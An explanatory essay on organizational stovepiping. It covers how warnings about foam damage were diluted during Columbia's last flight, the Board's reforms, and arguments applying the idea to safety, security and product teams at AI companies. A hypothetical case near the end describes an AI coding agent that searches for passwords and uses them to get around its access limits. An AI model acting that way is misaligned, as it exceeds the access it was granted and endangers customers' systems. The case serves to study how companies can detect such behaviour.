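# Organizational stovepiping: the Columbia accident inquiry and divided safety information in AI companies

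## How the foam warning travelled during Columbia's last flight, January 2003

Organizational stovepiping occurs when units of an organization pass information up and down their own reporting lines but seldom to one another. Such units are called stovepipes, after the pipe that carries smoke straight up from a stove, or silos. Stovepiping affects safety because the facts that reveal a danger may be spread across several units, while the person who has to decide hears from only one or two. A standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003, which killed seven astronauts. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, and at its contractors had worried for two weeks about damage to the left wing, but many of their concerns never reached the managers running the flight. Writers on AI have since argued that safety, security and product teams in AI companies are separated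 in a similar way.

The fullest account of the accident is *Report Volume I* (2003) by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board ("the Board"), which had 13 members and a staff of more than 120. The news site Spaceflight Now reprinted the Board's day-by-day chronology of the flight, and its *Initial Foam Strike Identification* supplies much of the detail below.

### The shuttle and the people who ran it

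A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank and two solid rocket boosters. The tank held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, the hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. An inch of insulating foam kept the propellants from boiling and ice from forming on the outside. Workers built up a thicker ramp of foam by hand near the orbiter's nose, where a fitting called the bipod joined the orbiter to the tank.

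A heat shield protected the orbiter during its return to Earth. Light silica tiles covered most of the surfaces that grew hot. The nose and the leading edges of the wings, where the air reached 2,800 to 3,000 degrees, had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a material moulded from layers of graphite cloth.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 on a 16-day science mission. After 81.7 seconds, a large piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp and hit the leading edge of the left wing, around the eighth carbon-carbon panel. The crew noticed nothing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, superheated air entered through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing's aluminium structure. The orbiter broke up over Texas 16 minutes before its scheduled landing.

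About 17,500 NASA employees and contractors supported the flight, according to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a teaching case based on the Board's report. Three NASA centers did most of the shuttle work. Johnson Space Center in Houston housed the shuttle program's managers and mission control, Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contracts for the tank, engines and boosters, and Kennedy Space Center in Florida prepared and launched the vehicle. United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with more than 10,000 employees, handled day-to-day operations. Boeing was also United Space Alliance's subcontractor for the orbiter, with engineers in Houston and Huntington Beach, California.

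Johnson was also divided internally. The Space Shuttle Program Office, under Ron Dittemore, was responsible for flying the shuttle. During a flight, the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham, made the decisions, with engineering advice from a support group called the Mission Evaluation Room. NASA's own structural and thermal specialists at Johnson worked in the Engineering Directorate, under Frank Benz. The flight controllers belonged to a third organization, Mission Operations.

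### Foam loss before Columbia

Shuttle flight numbers did not always follow launch order. Columbia's last flight was STS-107, and the two flights before it were STS-112 and STS-113.

On STS-112, in October 2002, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp and hit one of the boosters. The engineers who review launch film, the Intercenter Photo Working Group, recommended that the program classify the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as it had every other known loss of bipod foam. A program panel under Dittemore declined and told the tank project at Marshall to find the cause by 5 December. That deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight.

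Managers, including Dittemore and Ham, met on 31 October to decide whether STS-113 was ready to fly. The tank project argued on two slides that foam loss had never been a "safety of flight" issue and that nothing about the ramp had changed. The Board found that the ramp's design had changed and considered the remaining reasons exceptionally weak. The managers changed the wording to "accepted risk" and cleared the launch. The documents for Columbia's readiness review did not mention the STS-112 foam loss. Program rules did not require them to, because the loss had never been labelled an anomaly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of gradual acceptance normalization of deviance.

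Ham looked at the two slides again on 21 January, while Columbia was in orbit, and wrote to Dittemore that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". In its chronology, the Board interprets this as a sign that her attention had moved to the next launch, which a flawed rationale would delay.

### Three requests for pictures

Film reviewers at Marshall spotted the foam strike on the morning of 17 January, and their colleagues at Kennedy found it on sharper film within the hour. They had never seen so large a piece hit the orbiter so late in the ascent. No camera showed the damage. One tracking site had lost Columbia, one had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus, and one filmed only the top of the wing. The same day, the reviewers e-mailed a report with video clips to hundreds of people across NASA and its contractors, and Ham and Dittemore heard of the strike by telephone.

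Concern about the strike spread less evenly. By that afternoon, before any analysis had begun, senior managers in the program and at United Space Alliance had agreed that the matter could wait until after the holiday weekend. But United Space Alliance engineers classed the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience. Under standing procedures, the analysts should then have become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties under the Mission Evaluation Room. Instead they became the Debris Assessment Team, which had no program manager leading it and little guidance beyond a deadline of 24 January. Its chairs were Pam Madera of United Space Alliance and Rodney Rocha of the Engineering Directorate, NASA's designated chief engineer for the heat shield. Rocha's *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011) lists "who owns us?" among the team's unanswered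 questions.

Three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit set out from different places:

- Bob Page, who chaired the photo group, asked Wayne Hale on 17 January. Hale was a shuttle program manager at Kennedy who held a Top Secret clearance and knew how NASA obtained military images. On 22 January he telephoned a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who was not the designated contact, and then asked Mission Operations to make the request official.
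- Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager with employees on the Debris Assessment Team, telephoned Lambert Austin on 21 January. Austin headed systems integration for the shuttle program. He called a Defense Department support office and said that he was only gathering information, but officers there began to act on the call.
- The Debris Assessment Team decided on its own request on 21 January, after its first formal meeting. The usual route led through the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team to a flight controller. Managers from those two bodies had taken little part in the team's work, however, and Rocha wrote to Paul Shack, a manager in his own Engineering Directorate. Could NASA, he asked, "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance"?

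Because Rocha chose to send his request through Engineering, program managers regarded it as something the engineers would like to have rather than an operational need.

On the morning of 22 January, Hale's call reached US Strategic Command, where a planner began to look for suitable cameras and telescopes. Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done. Ham then asked three members or staff of the program's management bodies and a flight director whether they had a "requirement" for images. All four said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike. At 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of NASA's request, a NASA liaison officer called Strategic Command and withdrew it.

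Her reported reasons were that turning Columbia to make the wing visible would interrupt the experiments, that earlier pictures had been poor, and that she doubted the crew could repair any damage. Secrecy also played a part. The Board noted that nobody in the flight's operational chain of command had the clearance needed to know about national imaging capabilities. This compartmentalization, a deliberate limit on who may know something, left managers judging the worth of pictures from systems they knew little about. It does not entirely excuse them, because the Board also found no sign that anyone at NASA, United Space Alliance or Boeing had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

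Shack told Rocha of the decision at 11:45 a.m., writing that the orbiter managers were "not requesting any outside imaging help". Rocha had asked Shack for that help the day before, so the message looked like a refusal. In fact, Ham had been responding partly to Hale's call, which began with the photo group at Kennedy. The Debris Assessment Team did not know that others had made requests through different routes, and at their meeting that afternoon they speculated about why the program had turned them down.

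A United Space Alliance manager had meanwhile told Madera that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what the phrase meant, most of them shrugged. To show that the need was mandatory, the team had to show that the damage might be dangerous, but it needed the images to do that, so its members concluded that they could not meet that requirement.

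Rocha drafted an e-mail that evening calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the Board that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management. Rocha later said the advice at the time was not to e-mail managers in high positions. He also quoted a remark from the management side, "I integrate information down, not upward", which describes a stovepipe.

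A second attempt to get pictures, on 23 January, also failed. According to the chronology that Spaceflight Now reprinted, a Mission Operations representative offered to pursue them through her own organization, and Rocha declined because he thought the program would still have to agree. She and a colleague raised the matter with a flight director anyway. By Rocha's account, however, he asked for this attempt himself.

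Some warnings did reach managers. An hour after the cancellation, Ham asked Austin and another manager whether foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. Austin's reply that afternoon began with "NO". He wrote that foam damage could lead to a loss of structural integrity during re-entry, and he listed the carbon-carbon panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, a Johnson engineer, agreed that damage from a large enough piece could lead to a hole burning through the skin, but he expected nothing worse than a gouge in a few tiles. Managers relied on Schomburg, whose expertise was in tiles, and nobody pressed the difference between tiles and carbon-carbon.

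NASA's safety staff also heard about the imaging question. The agency's highest-ranking safety official said on 22 January that he would defer to shuttle management. On 29 January the head of space flight at headquarters discussed an offer of military imaging. The Mission Management Team had by then found no safety issue, so he would accept the offer only at low priority, and no one took any pictures.

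### How the damage estimate lost its uncertainty

Without pictures the Debris Assessment Team had to calculate. It used Crater, an equation that engineers had devised in 1966 for micrometeoroid impacts and later adapted to shuttle tiles. Crater gives the depth p to which a projectile penetrates:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρₚ^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (Sₜ^(1/4) · ρₜ^(1/6))

L, d and ρₚ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile. V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the tile, V₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and Sₜ and ρₜ are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical, so the equation is reliable only within the range of the tests used to derive it. Those tests used projectiles of up to about 3 cubic inches against single tiles. Larger projectiles had not been tested because nobody believed that larger debris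 could hit the orbiter.

Boeing engineers worked through the weekend, and one of their estimates put the foam at 20 by 16 by 6 inches. That is 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The Board later preferred a figure of 1,200 cubic inches, which is still 400 times the volume of that piece.

The engineer who ran Crater was certified but had used it only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. Until that month, Boeing's experienced team in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen such work. Columbia's flight was the first after Boeing moved the responsibility to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the California team. The shuttle program had predicted in an October 2002 assessment that moving Boeing functions out of Huntington Beach would raise the risk to flights through 2003. The Board thought the Huntington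 Beach team might have cautioned against using Crater so far outside its limits.

The Crater equation predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team set this result aside because the equation had overstated the damage in small-scale tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were true of small projectiles, but no one knew whether they held at several hundred times the volume.

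For the carbon-carbon panels, the analysts had only a similar formula, based on 1984 tests with small cylinders of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. Only one of the debris paths they calculated led to a panel, at 21 degrees, and they reasoned that foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uneasy about this reasoning, but the team did not analyse the panels further. Rocha has since argued that a simple calculation would have been better. Newton's second law, applied to a piece of foam that stops within its own length, gives a peak force of thousands of pounds, far more than he thought a panel could bear.

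The findings then went up through three layers. Boeing titled one slide with the claim that test data indicated "conservatism" and put the comparison of 1,920 cubic inches with 3 in the bottom line, under six levels of headings and bullets. Readers had to know for themselves what the comparison meant. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the display of evidence, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

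Madera and Rocha's team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, at 7 a.m. on 24 January. So many engineers came that they lined the hallway. The briefing had been shortened to fit the schedule but still took 40 minutes. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that the strike was far outside Crater's database, but it concluded that its analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue. Those present felt that management heard the conclusion but not the doubts. Rocha partly blames the team, writing that its final assessment did not clearly emphasize how uncertain the modelled damage was.

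An hour later McCormack summarized the work for the Mission Management Team in three minutes, without the slides. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this" about the size of the debris and the place and angle of impact. He left out that the model was being used hundreds of times beyond the range of its test data and that, taken at face value, it had predicted penetration. Ham restated the result as "no catastrophic damage", with tiles to be replaced after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the minutes did not mention the foam strike. In *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003), Tufte called the process "double filtering", though he faulted senior managers too for not looking beneath the optimistic surface.

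The crew received even less information. Late on 23 January, before the team analysing the foam strike had reported, a flight director wrote to Columbia's commander and pilot that experts saw no concern for tile or carbon-carbon damage. He mentioned the strike only in case a reporter asked about it.

Some engineers kept working on the problem. Rocha told McCormack on 26 January that Ham had probably been left thinking the analysis was complete when one case remained open. McCormack corrected this the next day, by which time the analysis had found the last case safe too. An engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, in Virginia, simulated landings with two flat tires and found them survivable but very serious. He sent his favourable results to a wide group at Johnson, but his worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. None of this reached the Mission Management Team.

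### Four kinds of failure

The table below sorts these events by where the information stopped, although they are often described as a single breakdown in communication. Neither the Board nor NASA sorted them this way.

| Kind of failure | Examples from the flight | Stovepiping in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Never known | Nobody on the ground knew that the wing had a hole in it. Nobody had tested Crater on debris of that size. | No |
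| Known but not passed on | Rocha did not send his e-mail. The Houston engineers did not draw on Huntington Beach's experience. The tire simulations stayed among engineers. | Yes |
| Passed on without its uncertainty | The factor of 640 dropped out between the slide and the Mission Management Team. The crew heard that there was no concern. | Yes |
| Received but not acted on | Managers accepted the STS-112 foam loss. Ham had Austin's "NO". Safety officials deferred to the program. | No |

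Better communication between units would have helped only where someone had information that others lacked. It could not have supplied a photograph that no one had taken, and it would have added little for a manager who had already read that foam could destroy the orbiter.

The cancelled requests are harder to classify. Ham knew from Austin that people wanted pictures, but Wald and Schwartz report her saying that she spent much of 22 January trying to find out who those people were and never learned. If so, the Debris Assessment Team's need was known but not passed on, and the fault lay in the reporting lines. The Board, however, thinks it likely that Austin told her that morning about White's call and the worries of White's employees on the team. In that case, she could have found the engineers with one more telephone call, and the failure belongs at least partly in the last row.

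## What the Board concluded and what NASA changed, 2003 onward

The Board published its findings in August 2003. It did not blame the organizational side of the accident on Ham, or on anyone else who had handled the requests for pictures. Too many investigators find the part that broke and the person closest to it, the Board wrote, and then wrongly believe that they have solved the problem. Its own statement of the organizational cause goes back to the compromises that won approval for the shuttle in 1972. Years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one came later. Under those conditions, four harmful practices had taken hold at NASA:

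- reliance on past success in place of sound engineering, such as testing
- organizational barriers that blocked safety information and stifled disagreement
- a lack of integrated management across the parts of the program
- an informal chain of command that operated outside the rules.

Among the Board's findings, the barriers and the lack of integrated management come closest to stovepiping. The word "stovepipe" does not appear in the Board's chapter on organizational causes or in its chapter comparing Columbia with Challenger, the shuttle lost in 1986. A NASA review team had called the shuttle program's culture "too insular" in 1999, and the Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, had written of "management isolation" at Marshall. Calling Columbia a case of stovepiping is therefore an interpretation of the Board's findings, and it fits some of them better than others.

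### Nobody assessed the whole shuttle

The Board's findings most relevant to stovepiping concern integrated risk assessment, in which someone who sees what every unit has found judges the danger to the whole system. The Board found that no office or person in program management was responsible for producing such an assessment above the subsystem level. NASA had made little or no progress towards one in two decades.

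The program had a Systems Integration Office, but it handled every shuttle system except the orbiter. The Orbiter Office had its own managers, who ranked above their counterparts in integration. It usually sent no representative to the Integration Control Board, and its staff contributed only when asked. Responsibility for foam strikes shifted between offices because the foam came off one part of the shuttle and hit another. Sometimes the Orbiter Office was responsible, sometimes the tank office at Marshall was, and sometimes nobody declared an anomaly, so no one kept the problem long enough to put the responses together.

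Hazard analysis had the same gap. United Space Alliance delegated the work to Boeing. From 2001 the program no longer required Boeing to consider how hazards in one part of the shuttle might affect another, and Boeing analysed components and subsystems separately. After the accident, NASA drew up fault trees, diagrams of every conceivable sequence of events that could make a system fail, and these made it clearer how much the earlier analysis had left out. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003), the tree for the orbiter alone had 234 elements, while the tree for interactions between parts of the shuttle had 295 faults involving more than one element, as well as hundreds of links to other components.

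The program's main problem-reporting database included only those foam strikes that managers had declared In-Flight Anomalies. They had declined to classify the foam loss on STS-112 that way, so an engineer who searched the database for a trend would have missed the most recent large loss before Columbia's flight.

The Board also found that the shuttle program's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 were in categories that could cause the loss of the orbiter and its crew. Of those, 3,233 had waivers, which allowed the shuttle to fly with a component that NASA could not redesign or replace. More than 36 percent of the waivers, or at least 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. These figures show neglect more than stovepiping, since the program already had the information in those waivers but did not revisit it.

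Safety staff might have put the scattered information together, but they depended for funding on the program they were meant to check. The program manager had a safety staff of one and bought further help from the centers. At Johnson, one division chief represented the center, the program and headquarters on safety, and also ran a pre-launch review that covered his own work. Hal Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, told senators in May 2003 that the safety organization sat right beside the decision-maker but had nothing behind it, according to a transcript in SpaceRef's *Hearing on the Space Shuttle Columbia Investigation* (2003).

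Board member Brigadier General Duane Deal gave a purer example of a stovepipe in a supplement to *Report Volume II*. Quality inspectors at Kennedy had drawn up a plan to monitor contractors' work, and Shuttle program management agreed that NASA needed it. Kennedy never put the plan into effect, and nobody told program management.

### Independent staff, shared information

The Board made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Three of the 29 addressed the divided organization:

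- **R7.5-1:** NASA should create an independent Technical Engineering Authority to own the shuttle's technical requirements. It alone would grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.
- **R7.5-2:** The safety office at headquarters should have direct authority over the program's entire safety organization, and its own resources.
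- **R7.5-3:** NASA should reorganize the integration office so that it covered every part of the shuttle, including the orbiter.

For these three, NASA needed only a detailed plan before the next launch.

If the new authority had existed in October 2002, it would have decided whether to declare the STS-112 foam loss an anomaly, instead of Dittemore's panel. An anomaly label would have put the loss into the database and made it harder to leave out of the documents for Columbia's readiness review.

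Some remedies moved people out of the program while others were meant to connect its parts, and these aims can conflict. Safety staff who do not need a program's money can contradict its managers, but they may also hear less about its engineers' work. An independent safety organization could easily become another stovepipe. The Board found that NASA's system safety engineering was already separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence design. But dependence had also blocked information, since staff who relied on the program's support were less able to report problems throughout the organization.

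The Board found the two aims combined at Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Department of Energy organization responsible for nuclear propulsion in American warships. The engineers who own the technical requirements there do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and safety is part of those engineers' own job. They also have several ways to share information. Contractors put their recommendations into formal, peer-reviewed letters, and people at every level learn of technical decisions that affect their work. Senior headquarters staff rotate through posts in the field. Leaders ask for minority opinions and, if there are none, must examine the matter critically themselves. An engineer whose warning stalls on one route can try another, whereas Rocha had raised the matter with Shack and then deferred to management.

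Naval Reactors had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. That record cannot show how much the reporting paths contributed, because the Board chose organizations that had succeeded and did not look for others with similar paths that had failed. Running reactors in regular service is also a different problem from flying the shuttle, which had spent about three years in orbit altogether. The Board cautioned that redundant warning systems add complexity, which can itself cause failures. It drew this point from normal accident theory, which holds that complex organizations running complex technology will eventually fail.

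NASA had also reorganized after the Challenger accident, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of its main report. The Rogers Commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and the centers kept their own safety organizations. It also moved control of the shuttle program from Johnson to headquarters to prevent communication failures, but by 2003 the program was back at Johnson. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote of NASA's system safety program that the title remained but "the essence is gone".

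### What NASA did

NASA committed to all the return-to-flight recommendations. In January 2004 it published *A Renewed Commitment to Excellence*, a review of how the Board's report applied to the rest of the agency. The Mission Management Team practised on simulated emergencies, and crews received a sensor boom for inspecting the heat shield in orbit. NASA arranged for the government's imagery agency to treat pictures of every shuttle flight as a standard requirement, so engineers would no longer have to prove a "mandatory need". A new NASA Engineering and Safety Center at Langley could examine a program's technical problems from outside the program.

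The Return to Flight Task Group, a panel NASA had appointed to check this work, concluded in 2005 that the agency had met 12 of the 15 recommendations, including the one requiring a plan for the organizational reforms. NASA had not fully met the other three, which were to stop the tank from shedding debris, harden the orbiter and develop a way to repair it in orbit. The shuttle Discovery took off on 26 July 2005, and its tank lost another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. The next shuttle flew almost a year later.

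Seven members of the Task Group thought a count of recommendations gave too favourable a picture. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, acknowledged real improvements but wrote that NASA still lacked an integrated view of risk. Their observations went beyond the Task Group's charter and were not its formal verdict, but they wrote them before Discovery's launch and supported them with detailed examples.

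One example closely resembles the handling of foam before the accident. An early analysis suggested that the carbon-carbon panels could withstand impacts of 1,500 foot-pounds. NASA made this figure a requirement for the tank project, which modified its tanks so that they would not shed debris that hit harder. After the tanks had been modified, tests showed that real panels could not reliably withstand nearly that much. The tank project had received its limit before the orbiter project knew what the orbiter could survive. When members of the Task Group asked whether the tank would change once the modelling was complete, they were told that NASA was "changing the models so we don't have to change the tank".

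The integration office had not imposed common standards. When a Task Group member asked why design reviews varied so much between projects, the office replied that it set no standard process because Marshall and Johnson operated differently. The program's main document on integrated risk listed no authors, had no approval signatures, and marked some risks as accepted without explaining why.

Most of the seven members' criticism, though, was not about divided information. Although NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, Crippen and colleagues observed that "more people were talking, but not many more were listening". Position and strength of personality still often settled decisions. The members also noted that NASA's human spaceflight programs did not use Challenger as a case study, whereas Naval Reactors had taught the accident's lessons to more than 5,000 of its own people.

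NASA kept the independent technical authority but changed its form. It introduced the authority in early 2005 as a network of senior engineers who held warrants from the agency's chief engineer. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, replaced the warrants with a line of authority through the engineering organizations of the centers. Engineers in this line can still take a disagreement past a program manager, and the program does not pay for their work as technical authorities. This arrangement kept much of the independence the Board wanted, but it made the remedy depend partly on the centers, whose separateness the Rogers Commission had criticized.

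### How much stovepiping explains

The Board called the Debris Assessment Team's lack of connection to the Mission Management Team and the Mission Evaluation Room the "single most compelling reason" for poor communication about the debris. This judgement is the strongest support for the stovepipe interpretation. The missing connection explains why engineers did not know who had asked for pictures or why the requests had failed, but not why managers considered the danger so small in the first place.

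Vaughan's normalization of deviance explains that better. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam to hit the orbiter. After the first strike, engineers concluded that the vehicle could tolerate the damage, which set a precedent. They then took later strikes as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted, and each larger strike expanded what they considered normal. Vaughan had traced the same process in NASA's handling of the rubber O-ring seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. Spaceflight Now reported that she told the Board she heard "echoes of Challenger" in how NASA managers had come to accept serious problems.

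This process can happen without a barrier between units. Everyone in the program could know about foam, and the readiness reviews approved it openly. Before Challenger, engineers working on the boosters had written a series of documents showing their growing worry, but the Board found nothing comparable about foam. No unit is known to have held a warning about foam in the years before Columbia that other units had not seen.

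Vaughan's other term, structural secrecy, is closer to stovepiping. It means that division of labour and hierarchy hide information without anyone intending to. Specialists cannot follow one another's work in detail, so they rely on summaries, which become shorter and more confident as they move up the hierarchy. The factor of 640 disappeared in this way. Unlike stovepiping, structural secrecy can persist after an organization opens more channels between its units, because doubts are still lost if each channel carries only conclusions.

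Another explanation is that people stayed silent. In *Facing Ambiguous Threats* (2006), Michael Roberto, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson used Columbia to study warnings that might or might not mean disaster. They argued that organizations tend to play down such threats and wait, when they should investigate as though the threat were real. People also hesitate to raise a worry they cannot prove, especially with someone senior who seems to have decided already. For example, the Board found that engineers from the Debris Assessment Team did not speak up when Ham asked at a meeting whether anyone had anything else to say. Safety representatives attended the meetings of all three bodies that dealt with the strike, where they listened and agreed. Another reporting line would not have helped these engineers and safety representatives much, because they were already in touch with the decision-makers.

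Managers knew about the foam strike but still declined to get pictures of the shuttle. According to the Board, they were convinced, without having studied the question, that they could do nothing in an emergency. If that had been true, pictures would have been of little use to the crew.

To test that belief, the Board asked NASA for plans to repair Columbia or rescue its crew, assuming that NASA had recognized the damage early and acted quickly, with no regard to risk. The Board acknowledged that these assumptions were not necessarily realistic. In the repair plan, the astronauts would have filled the hole in the wing with scraps of metal and a bag of water left to freeze. NASA's engineers rated this as high risk because so much about it was unknown.

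A rescue looked more promising. By saving power and air, Columbia's crew could have lasted until about 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin would have run out. Workers at Kennedy Space Center were already preparing the shuttle Atlantis for launch on 1 March. Working around the clock, they could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping necessary checks. The engineers called a rescue challenging but feasible, although Atlantis would have flown with the same kind of foam on its tank.

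For a rescue by Atlantis to work, managers would have needed to be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January. NASA withdrew its request for pictures that day. The Debris Assessment Team's deadline was 24 January, so even a perfectly clear briefing then would probably have come too late.

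## How the argument was carried over to AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Writers on AI have drawn more on the Challenger accident than on Columbia. By 2023, people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI were citing Challenger as a warning to AI companies. They argued that NASA had put keeping up the pace of launches ahead of safety. They wanted companies to appoint a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reported to the board of directors. They wrote mainly about safety culture, or how seriously people take safety in their everyday work, rather than about barriers between teams.

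The argument also reached AI less directly, through Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose methods treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld had studied NASA's safety program after Columbia and thought that other industries shared many of its faults. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applied Leveson's work to AI. Leveson's requirements for managers include a safety information system, which collects what people learn about hazards.

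Two papers from 2026 come closer to describing stovepiping. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned. (AUC, area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) They treat Challenger as the standard example of an organization that failed to combine what its members knew about a risk. Some people in the scattered teams at NASA and its contractors understood the danger to the O-rings, but the launch decision was not based on what they knew.

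One of the six lessons, poor risk perception, includes information fragmented across an organization. Another, which Kroll and colleagues call "No Bad News", is about organizations that reject information they already have. For example, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank then changed the assumptions in its model and collapsed about two and a half years later.

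In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) take four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and look for them in the companies building the most capable AI models. One is Vaughan's structural secrecy. They write that safety teams, product teams and leadership have different incentives and "different information environments", and that as a result safety researchers' concerns "may not reach or influence deployment decisions".

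Neither of the 2026 papers mentions the Columbia accident or uses the words "silo" or "stovepipe". The Armstrong Institute's *Lessons from rocket science to inform healthcare artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on Columbia, but it is about AI in medicine. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) criticizes "siloed approaches", meaning the separation between safety, which deals with harm from the AI system itself, and security, which protects the system from attackers. The comparison between Columbia's divided units and an AI company's teams therefore rests partly on a theory developed from a different accident.

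### What each team knows

AI companies are organized in different ways, but their safety, security and product teams usually keep different records. The table shows what each team typically knows and how a serious problem might appear to it. In this hypothetical case, a company is a week away from launching an AI agent that writes software on customers' computers.

| Team | What it usually knows | What it sees in this case | Its harmless explanation |
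|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Evaluation results and odd model behaviour | In 3 of 2,000 test runs, the agent searched for passwords in files unrelated to its task | A clumsy search for settings |
| Security | Attempted intrusions and access logs | An account for automated jobs logged in to a server it does not normally use | A badly configured script |
| Product | User reports and launch plans | Two trial customers say the agent changed files that it was only supposed to read | A mistake in the customers' settings |

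Together, the reports suggest that the agent finds passwords and uses them to get around limits on its access. The launch would give it access to thousands of customers' systems.

A simple calculation shows how much difference it makes to combine the reports. Suppose that, before any of them came in, a well-informed employee would have put the chance of such behaviour at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each report is five times as likely if the agent behaves this way as if it does not. One report raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 percent. If the reports are independent, all three raise the odds to 125 to 99:

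(1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99, or about 56 percent.

A team that sees only its own report might reasonably log it and move on, while someone who saw all three would probably stop the launch. The figures are invented, and the reports may not be independent. For example, one faulty permissions system could have caused both the strange login and the changed files. An investigator would need both teams' records to check for that, and to check whether the logins happened during the safety team's test runs.

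Which team is responsible for the problem is also unclear, because the safety team handles models that look for passwords and the security team handles unauthorized logins. NASA's offices had the same difficulty deciding who was responsible for foam strikes.

The teams may be looking at different systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers run many versions of their models at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Changing a filter or connecting a new tool after the safety team has tested a model can alter how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from an examination of one part, even if that examination is sound.

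The customers would have suffered the same harm if the head of safety had combined the three reports and warned the chief executive, and the chief executive had launched the agent anyway. In that case, better communication between teams would not have prevented the harm.

### Blocked information or overruled advice?

Barkett and colleagues' phrase "reach or influence" covers both versions of this case, although the two need different remedies. They note that companies may document the findings of red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, without giving those findings the authority to change a decision. These findings may well have reached the people in charge, so this part of the support for the phrase concerns only influence.

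They also rely on safety researchers who left AI companies and criticized them in public. Most of this criticism seems to describe advice that was overruled. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained about its priorities, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike was in a good position to be heard, since he was an executive and led the company's work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month earlier, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

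A single anonymous source, a former OpenAI employee, did describe something like a stovepipe. This person told a journalist in April 2025 that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

However, resignations are a poor way to detect blocked information. Employees can resign over a warning they know management rejected, but they cannot protest a missing fact if they never learn that another team had it. The shortage of complaints about blocked information therefore does not show that information moves freely inside AI companies.

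Barkett and colleagues write that their evidence is consistent with normalization of deviance but does not prove it, because the same resignations and policy changes could come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. As one way to tell the difference, they suggest studying how companies revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen the thresholds for action. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves and become more permissive.

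This test would help detect normalization but would be of little use for detecting stovepiping, because a policy can become stricter while teams still keep their findings to themselves. For that, a researcher would need internal records of who knew what and when.

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, and they accept that these cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. The sample includes no organizations that had the same divisions but avoided disaster. The comparison with AI is also harder to make because engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but they often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

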